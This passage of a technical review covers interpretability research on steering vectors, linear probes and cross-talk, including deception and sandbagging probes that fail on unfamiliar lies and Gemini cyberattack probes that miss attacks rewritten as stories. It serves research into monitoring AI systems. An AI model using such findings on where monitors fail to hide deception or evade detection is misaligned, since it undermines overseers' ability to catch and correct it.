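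They also measured how much the dictionary changes between training runs by training each of four designs three times, with different random starting points and data orders, and matching each latent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine between matched decoder columns ranged from 0.43 for Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries, to 0.71 for JumpReLU. Only 3% to 25% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9. The overall patterns of overlap and effective interference were stable across the same runs. An estimate of how much interference a type of SAE has may therefore still apply after retraining, but a particular latent found to be free of cross-talk may have no counterpart in the new dictionary.

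## Whether the direction that reads a feature also changes it

Researchers often use one vector both to read a feature and to steer a model, as with the persona vectors described earlier. Whether one vector can do both depends on the products b_i · a_j, which also determine cross-talk.

### Rows for reading, columns for writing

The two features from before have the writing directions a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a researcher reads feature 1 with b1 = (1, −0.75) and reads feature 2 along its own writing direction, so that b2 = (0.6, 0.8). The products are:

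| | Writing feature 1 (a1) | Writing feature 2 (a2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading feature 1 (b1) | 1 | 0 |
| Reading feature 2 (b2) | 0.6 | 1 |

Each row shows everything that affects one reading, and each column shows everything that changes when someone writes one feature into the activation. The row for feature 1 has no cross-talk, so b1 reads feature 1 perfectly. But adding a1 also raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.6, so writing feature 1 has a side effect. The reading of feature 2 picks up feature 1, but adding a2 leaves the reading of feature 1 unchanged.

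The side effect changes behaviour only if the model reads feature 2 along a direction similar to b2. If b2 is only a researcher's probe, the extra 0.6 is a false reading, because feature 2 itself hasn't changed. If the next layer also reads feature 2 along b2, the model will behave as though feature 2 were partly present. The full table therefore needs rows for the model's readers as well as the researcher's probes, and whether steering works depends on the model's readers.

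Side effects grow with steering strength. In the earlier example with a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, writing one feature at ten times its normal value causes as much cross-talk as 100 ordinary active features, which pushes about 687 absent features above a threshold of 0.5. At twenty times the normal value, the number rises to about 55,000. The overlaps between directions are fixed, so the same features cross the threshold every time.

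Using b1 itself as a steering vector causes a different problem. Since b1 equals 1.56 a1 − 0.94 a2, adding it weakens feature 2 by 0.6 for every unit it adds to feature 1. The next table compares b1 and a1 with the best linear reader for a noise variance of 1, which lies between them:

| Direction | Reading: cross-talk from feature 2, relative to the signal | Writing: change in feature 2 per unit of feature 1 |
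|---|---|---|
| a1 = (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best reader with noise, (1, −0.29) | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| b1 = (1, −0.75) | 0 | −0.60 |

Of the three directions, the one that reads the feature perfectly is the worst at changing it, and vice versa. No direction does both perfectly here because the two writing directions overlap.

### The best probe and the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the same trade-off in three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they computed a family of directions proportional to

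(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. λ has the same role as the noise variance in the example above. A small λ gives a direction that, like b1, cancels other sources of variation, and a very large λ gives the difference of means, like a1. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

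They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on new examples. To score it as a steering vector, they added it to the activation and measured how much the model's preference shifted towards a true answer over the best false one, or towards positive words over negative ones. Adding a larger vector increases both the intended shift and the side effects, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

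Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. This held for both concepts in all three models.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probes did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference of means hardly steered the model at all. The pattern is very consistent, but the combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they aren't 60 independent confirmations.

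The size of the loss from steering with a probe is less consistent. In the main experiment, the sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering acted on prompts made of the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which probing and steering used matched texts:

| Concept and model | AUROC of the best probe | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the difference of means | Same, with matched texts |
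|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, a good sentiment probe had only 22% to 54% of the steering effect of the difference of means, although it had seemed to be a decent steering vector with the original texts. The 1.30 for truthfulness in Gemma is high because the matched version dropped an instruction from the prompt. This cut the effect of the difference of means by two-thirds, which made everything else look better by comparison.

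Most of the pattern can be explained if behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the difference of means. A direction's relative effect should then be its cosine with the difference of means, multiplied by how much harder it can push within the same side-effect limit. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the direction could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so most of its length had no effect on behaviour. The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for Gemma, whose difference of means contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers it. The difference of means is therefore a better steering vector than a probe in most of these tests, although it can include a component that doesn't contribute to steering.

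Reading and writing directions also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps from each model's activations to every other model's. A steering vector is transferred with the map from the source model to the target, while a probe is transferred with the transpose of the map from target to source, in line with Yao and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of object. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts worse than neutral text.

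Reading and steering directions can also be used together. In a test with factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know", but only on questions that a probe had flagged. For the same loss of correct answers, this turned 29% of LLaMA's uncertain errors into abstentions, compared with 25% when steering on every question. The figures were 25% and 12% in Qwen, and 17% and 15% in Gemma. Steering with the probe's own direction worked nearly as well as steering with the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, so the gap between reading and steering depends on the concept.

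### Which parts of a truth probe the model uses

A probe direction may combine features that affect the model's answer with features that only accompany the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model true and false statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and decomposed its activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents.

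For each latent, they computed two products with the same decoder column. The product with the probe direction gives the change in the probe's reading per unit of the latent. The product with the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" gives the change in the answer. In the table's terms, the first product uses a researcher's row and the second uses one of the model's own. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but most of the latents with the largest effect on the probe's reading were not among those with the largest effect on the answer.

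Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of latents from the activation. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe's reading changed most when they removed the probe-only latents, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. So some latents affect the probe's reading much more than the model's answers.

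The difference in flipped answers is partly expected, because the gradient estimates how removing a latent will change the answer. Latents with large gradients should therefore flip more answers. The difference also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, with flip rates of 12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

Ranking latents by their product with the probe direction also ignores how active they are. A latent with a large product contributes nothing to the probe's reading on inputs where its activation is zero. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected latents by their contribution to the reading, removing the top 16 flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the top 16 by product alone. Contribution to the reading was therefore a better guide to which latents drive the answer than the probe's weights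 alone.

On 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The intervention controlled which word the model produced but did not make it more truthful.

### Steering towards an answer that isn't readable yet

Steering can also succeed where a particular linear reader finds nothing. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. To build one, he averaged the model's activations on prompts with examples, such as pairs of opposites, and subtracted the average on prompts without them. He tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for a total of 72 cases.

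His linear reader was the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the activations of earlier layers. He counted a task as steerable if the function vector gave more than 10% accuracy, and as readable if the lens's top ten tokens included the right answer on more than 10% of examples at the best layer. He had expected cases where the answer was readable but steering failed, but found only three, all in Mistral models. In ten cases, steering worked but the lens failed.

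The lens might have failed because each layer uses slightly different coordinates. Nadaf fitted a scale and an offset for each dimension of each layer to correct for this, but that closed only one of the 14 gaps he tried it on. Small neural networks recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the information was present in nonlinear form in those five, but none of his decoders found it in the other five.

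A function vector supplies the task, however, and the lens is used to find the answer, so a direction that means "give the opposite" needn't resemble the one for the word "cold". The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32, after the model had computed them. Nadaf's results show that a good steering vector can have almost nothing in common with the directions that the output layer reads. They don't show that the task itself is unreadable, and a probe trained to recognise it might work in the early layers.

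On the ten tasks where the logit lens failed, steering changed the lens's readings by up to 91 percentage points in Mistral but hardly at all in Llama and Gemma, even though it worked equally well in all three models. Someone monitoring Llama or Gemma through the logit lens would therefore not notice the steering.

### When writing one concept moves its relatives

Mathematics is useful for studying the side effects of steering because the relationships between its concepts are known. Every square is a rectangle, so a text about squares should also register as about rectangles. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a vector for each mathematical concept by averaging activations on texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. Gangloff then steered two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards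 a more general concept while they wrote about a specific one.

Steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths. In the larger model, the added vector had to be between 15% and 55% as long as a typical activation. Within that range, the reading for the target concept rose more than the average for related concepts, and much more than the average for unrelated ones. Yet the target's increase typically ranked only 17th to 48th among 136 readings.

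This is partly due to the readers. When Gangloff inserted real sentences about the target concept into texts, without any steering, the concept's reading still ranked only 44th to 86th. A column of the table can therefore look bad because the readers in its rows are poor.

Subtracting the average of all the concept vectors from each one reduced the spillover. Vectors built against a single collection of general mathematics texts shared a large component, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.75 in the larger model. Adding one of these vectors raised the reading for the general concept by 0.27 standard deviations and the reading for the specific concept by 0.23. After the average was subtracted, the increases were 0.20 and 0.05. Gangloff used the concept vectors for both reading and steering, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner readings.

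Using the same vector to steer a model and to measure the result can also make steering look more successful than it is. On everyday arithmetic questions, inserting one sentence about a concept raised the concept's reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge model detected the new content. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference in the text's content.

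The reason may lie in how the rest of the model reads these directions. Gangloff used the average effect of small changes on the final layer to compute the direction that most increases the probability of a concept's name. He calls this a writing vector and the difference of means a reading vector. The table reverses their places. The difference of means belongs to a column because it estimates a writing direction, and the direction computed from the output belongs to a row because it gives the model's own sensitivity.

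The median cosine between the two directions was 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts, about what two unrelated directions would have. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. In the median case, adding an emotion's vector put the emotion's name among the 60 tokens whose probability rose most. For most mathematical concepts, the name ranked in the thousands or tens of thousands. The names of concepts with a higher cosine ranked closer to the top, as expected from the table.

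Some side effects are correct, though. Making a text more about squares should also make it more about rectangles, but the reverse needn't be true. A single set of vectors used for both reading and writing can't represent this asymmetry, because v_i · v_j always equals v_j · v_i. In Gangloff's test of 520 related pairs, texts about the specific concept scored higher on the general concept than texts about the general concept scored on the specific one in 54% to 59% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. He had scaled each reading by its usual value for its own concept, so only differences in the vectors' lengths could have produced an asymmetry. A linear probe trained on statements of the form "x is a c" separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, so the models represent distinctions that the concept vectors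 leave out.

### Overlap, real correlation or later processing

Side effects also appear in behaviour. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along the two axes of the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They built steering vectors from everyday dilemmas with two possible choices, and measured the models' probabilities of choosing each option in 300 new dilemmas. Their entanglement ratio is

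E = |change along the other axis| / |change along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means no side effect, and 1 means the side effect is as large as the intended change. The average ratios were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a prompt with a profile of a typical person from the target country reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53, but the other two models' ratios fell only slightly. For workplace dilemmas, the ratio stayed at 0.80 or above in all three models.

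At least three explanations are possible:

- **Overlapping directions:** the vector for secular values also pushes along the model's reader for self-expression.
- **Real correlation:** secular societies tend to value self-expression more, and the model has learned this from its training text.
- **Later processing:** the vector changes only secular values, but later layers infer the rest of the person's outlook from them.

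These can occur together. When two features really are correlated, training may give them overlapping directions, as with "December" and "Christmas", or later layers may learn to compute one from the other.

Dang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.474 between the two axes across countries in the human data. If the axes had equal spread, that correlation would predict a shift of 0.474 along one axis for each unit along the other, well below the models' 0.72 to 0.81. The comparison is rough because the spreads may differ. The steering vectors may also have mixed the two axes from the start. If the secular option in a dilemma usually involves more self-expression too, a difference of means includes both. The entanglement ratio alone can't separate these causes.

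Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested overlap directly by creating a link between two behaviours and then removing the overlap between their vectors. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on invented documents about characters who each have two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training alone, the model showed neither habit. When they added the steering vector for the duck style, the model began to discourage friendships.

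Across three such characters, steering towards one habit brought out the other in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers. The same method had no such effect on a model that had not been given the documents. Hahm and colleagues then removed from each steering vector its projection onto the vector for the other habit. The second habit still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, although it should have disappeared if overlap between the two vectors had caused the link. Each figure is the highest from a search over layers and strengths, and each behaviour had only ten test questions, so the small differences before and after the removal mean little.

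This is good evidence that overlap between the two vectors wasn't the whole cause, but it doesn't rule out every kind of overlap. Hahm and colleagues made the steering vector perpendicular to the direction in which the second habit moves the activation, but to block a linear side effect, it would have to be perpendicular to the direction along which the model reads that habit. Removing the overlap between two vectors can even create a side effect. In the two-feature example, removing a2's component from a1 leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has no effect on a reader pointing along a2 but changes the output of a reader pointing along (0, 1.25) by −0.6, although the original a1 had no effect on that reader.

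The stronger evidence for later processing comes from an experiment without a steering vector. When Hahm and colleagues prompted the trained model to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The trained model had apparently learned which habits belong to the same character, and a prompt was enough to trigger the association.

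The association can even pass through an intermediate habit. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After further training on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers to the relevant questions. No document mentioned the duck style and whisky together, so a correlation within individual documents can't explain this result. Of the studies of side effects described here, this one best separates overlap between vectors from a learned association. It doesn't show whether the later layers connect the habits by linear or nonlinear steps.

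### When one direction fits a behaviour badly

A steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why, using 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, he recorded the model's activation on 250 questions, once with an answer that showed the behaviour and once with an answer that didn't. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations.

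For behaviours whose individual differences had a high cosine with their average, steering had larger average effects and produced the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs. Their vectors also stabilised after fewer examples. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a behaviour is too nonlinear for one direction to approximate.

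If all the differences have length one, their average cosine with the steering vector equals the steering vector's length. Suppose that showing a behaviour moves half the activations by (0.2, 0.98) and the other half by (0.2, −0.98). The average is (0.2, 0), and the average cosine is 0.2. The steering vector keeps only the small part that the examples share, because the larger parts cancel out. This could happen with sycophancy if agreeing with the user means praising a policy to one person and attacking it to another.

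But a low cosine can also occur when a behaviour is linear. The behaviour might always move the activation by (0.2, 0), while other features that happen to change with the answer add a different large vector each time. The cosine would again be about 0.2, yet the average would be the right direction, and a stronger push along it could work well. Braun's measurements can identify behaviours that are hard to steer, but they can't show whether the cause is nonlinearity or variation in other features.

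Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. This doesn't prove that the model stores the behaviour in several places, because different vectors can have the same effect on a linear readout. For example, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 5) to an activation changes the readout along (1, 0) by 1.

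Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain the variation by keeping the assumption that an activation is a sum of concept directions but allowing the directions to overlap. For each input, there is an ideal change that would make the activation express the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs points partly along this ideal change and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part may strengthen the target concept on one input and competing concepts on another.

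If we know the ideal change, we can measure the size of the sideways part, but we can't predict its effect from that change alone. In the earlier plane with three features, for example, a change of (0.6, 0.8) could come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together. These involve different concepts, so the same sideways push can help in one case and hurt in the other.

Both accounts predict that the effect of steering will vary between inputs, so such variation doesn't favour either. A researcher could distinguish them by comparing inputs that have the same other concepts active at the same strengths. If overlap causes the variation, one steering vector should work about equally well on all of these inputs, but if the behaviour itself is nonlinear, the vector's effect should still vary with how strongly each input already shows the behaviour.

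## Detection on new data and in deployed monitors

A detector has to score activations correctly on inputs that its developers didn't have when they built it, but it doesn't have to change the model's behaviour. In those inputs, the concept it detects may take a different form than in the training data and may appear alongside different concepts. For example, developers might train a deception probe on role-play and then use it on a report about a company's share trades.

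### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher gives the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person, then trains a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe trains on "The blue whale is the" but not on the words that make the statement true or false. On some tests, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading, the original probe had an AUROC above 0.96.

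Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied the recipe on Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matching pair for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The matching pairs described specific types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. But the team picked the best of 23 pairs for each dataset after seeing the results, so some of the 0.108 is luck. On synthetic data, probes for a type of deception known in advance also often beat the original probe.

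Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The choice of layer, statements and tokens together explained about 6%, although Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers. In one dataset, where prompts press the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Using instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

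Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even stronger reversals in Mistral Small 3.1. They trained a logistic probe on general examples of lying and tested it on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained a new probe on each kind. The AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model were:

| Lie | General probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
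| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples. The comparison isn't exact, because the specialised probes read activations after a follow-up question. Probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on ordinary activations, in line with Kantamneni and colleagues' results.

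Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes within each of their datasets, and nine of the ten had an AUROC of at least 0.993. So in nearly every dataset, some direction separates lies from honest answers, and the general probes used the wrong one. That direction may not represent deception itself, though. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that good results on familiar data don't show whether a probe has learned a behaviour or something correlated with it.

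### What a deception probe can learn instead

A probe can succeed on the two-instruction task by recognising the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that made no relevant claim, so the lying label was the same under both instructions. Probes still distinguished the instructions. A high AUROC on the two-instruction task therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

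*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, applied the Goldowsky-Dill probes to text that only looks deceptive. In different tests, the model gave obviously sarcastic answers, translated someone else's lie, or spoke as a medieval peasant who didn't know the facts. The probes often flagged these responses as deceptive, although the researchers had labelled them all honest.

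von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight published linear probes they tested failed.

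To find out why, they built three datasets in which false answers had a property that true answers usually have. The false answers were more likely given the preceding text, agreed with the character's beliefs, or followed an instruction that the true ones broke. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". Every published probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. The failures therefore came largely from the training data rather than from a limit on linear readout.

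The two studies define a correct reading differently. von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answer as a lie because the model's default assistant would have answered differently. In *Position*, a medieval peasant's false answer counts as honest, since the character isn't trying to mislead anyone. A probe that is accurate by one standard raises false alarms or misses lies by the other.

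### Three causes with one symptom

A deception monitor could flag a conversation in which the model is writing a thriller for several reasons. The probe's reading direction may overlap with the writing direction for fiction, even if fiction was equally common in honest and deceptive training examples. Or the probe may have learned to treat fiction as a sign of deception because most of its deceptive examples were role-play. The model may also actually be deceiving the user.

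The monitor can give the same score in all three cases, although cross-talk from the fiction feature raises it in the first two and a rise in the deception feature itself raises it in the third.

The first two causes can also add up. In the earlier example with two features and noise, a correlation in the training data increased the existing cross-talk.

The remedy depends on why the monitor raised a flag. If it learned a correlate, better-balanced training data can remove it. If the overlap remains after that, a different layer or a nonlinear probe may help. If the model is deceiving the user, the flag is correct and the monitor needs no repair.

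### Switching one feature while the label stays fixed

A controlled test can separate the causes:

1. Collect inputs whose correct label is known from evidence other than the probe, such as honest answers.
2. Edit each input to switch only the suspected feature on or off, and measure how far the score moves. Compare this with harmless edits, such as replacing words with synonyms.
3. Check, again without the probe, that the label is still correct after the edit.
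4. Train a new probe on data in which the suspected feature is equally common in both classes, and repeat the measurement.

The causes predict different results:

| Cause | Correct label after the edit | Original probe's score | New probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap that training can't cancel | Same | Moves | Still moves |
| Correlate learned in training | Same | Moves | Hardly moves |
| Real change in the concept | Different | Moves | Moves |

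If the feature was absent from the original training data, training did not push the original probe to cancel the feature's cross-talk, but it does push the new probe to do so. The score would then stop moving, as it would if the original probe had learned the feature as a correlate of the label, so the researcher also has to check whether the feature and the label were correlated in the original data.

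Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, carried out all of these steps, though not for deception. He trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to read, for example, whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. He then used reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food, keeping an edit only if two language models both judged that it had left the opinion of the service unchanged.

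The next table gives the change in score as a share of the gap between the two target classes. Each range covers probes whose AUROCs were statistically tied with the best, to within 0.01:

| What the probe should read | What the edit changed | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Opinion of a product | Use of "I", "my" or "we" | 11–22% | 6–25% |
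| Opinion of a product | Use of "not" or "never" | 3–12% | 2–11% |

For some service probes, rewriting only the food sentence moved the score most of the way from good service to bad. This did not show up in their AUROC. Klein explains why with an example in which the score equals the target feature plus half of another feature, and each feature is 0 or 1. Inputs that have the target feature get scores of 1 or 1.5, and the rest get 0 or 0.5, so the ranking is perfect even though the score also depends on the other feature.

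Most of the effect came from the training data. First-person words are unrelated to opinion in ordinary product reviews, but the probes relied on them when the training data linked the two. After balanced training, the average change was at most 8% of the gap in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it was 2% to 28% in Qwen. Individual service scores changed more, typically by 25%, compared with 6% for harmless edits, but these changes partly cancelled out in the average.

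That remainder is good evidence that the directions overlap. The directions for food and service had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and Klein could roughly predict from the geometry how much a difference of means would respond to food. But food and service are related, possibly through a more general feature for a pleasant experience, so the result doesn't show that unrelated features cause errors this large.

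No deception study described here carries out the whole test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* does the central step, holding the label fixed and switching the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues add a probe trained on less correlated data. But in their three datasets, truth and the suspected feature change together, so a failure shows that the feature outweighed truth but not how much each contributed.

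### Finding a direction that transfers

When a probe relies on a correlate of the target concept, the same training data may still yield a better direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They limited each probe to a few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most.

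| Components available to the probe | AUROC, reports about insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 to 15 chosen using labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the middle row, a language model described what each component seemed to respond to and rated how well that would carry over to other situations. This method needed no data from the new tasks and closed 78% of the gap to the bottom row for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance was much less effective. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transferred, but a probe with access to everything gave more weight to other directions. The study used only one model and one training dataset, so 78% may not be typical.

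Klein also found two ways to make a probe less sensitive to an unwanted feature. In the service task with Qwen, the output of the probe with the best AUROC moved by 69% of the gap when the food changed. Choosing the probe that did best on reviews where food and service disagreed reduced this to 54%. Removing the food direction before training reduced it to 34% and lowered AUROC by only 0.007. Both methods require someone to identify and label the unwanted feature beforehand.

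Developers may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour, and training on more of the ordinary conversations can partly make up for the shortage. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, once with equally few negatives and once with many more. For the best five types of probe, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and by 0.055 for dishonest answers. This may be because the negatives are enough to learn how activations ordinarily vary, so the positives are needed only to find the direction in which the two classes differ.

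Adding one example written by a language model for every real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty for every real one made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. On spam text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. A handful of positives can therefore be enough for familiar data, but detection on new data remains a problem.

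*Did you lie?* (2026) follows a response with a yes-or-no question about it and applies a probe to the activation at the model's answer. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the median balanced accuracy across models (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82 on a varied set of lies. Two other wordings of the question gave 0.79.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that the model never puts into words. Some of its tests are designed to be impossible to solve from the transcript. For these, the researchers keep only questions that a model answers the same way in all ten tries, then give it a hint that makes it switch its answer. The transcript doesn't show what the model believed before the hint, so a probe that detects the switch must use more than the wording.

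### Google's probes for Gemini

Companies can train monitors on much more varied data and pass uncertain cases to a slower classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

The difficult part was long input. The test prompts included some with more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, while most of the probes had trained only on short ones. The main results were:

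| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
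| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging a probe's scores over tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack. Taking the highest moving average instead finds almost all of the attacks in long prompts but causes many more false alarms. This probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

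An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but in a very long prompt the harmful tokens still get too little weight. The rolling version, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and outputs the highest. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

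The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so they aren't linear readouts. Their success shows that Gemini's activations contain useful information about attacks, but not that one fixed direction is enough to detect them. The plain linear probe was only somewhat worse on short prompts. It failed on long ones because of how it combined tokens, not because of overlapping features.

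Google's team chose thresholds by giving a missed attack a weight of 5, a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, and a false alarm on a harmless security question a weight of 2. The chosen probe accordingly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts.

One monitor pairs a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides when its score is clearly high or low and passes the remaining prompts on. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than either had alone, although the error bars overlap. When another model rewrote attacks as stories to evade detection, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

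### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but it applies to nearly all the traffic, while the detection rate applies only to the attacks. If p is the share of prompts that are attacks, D the share of attacks detected and F the share of ordinary prompts flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

With the rolling attention probe's figures for short prompts, a million prompts would give:

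| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,140 | 6,930 | 57% |
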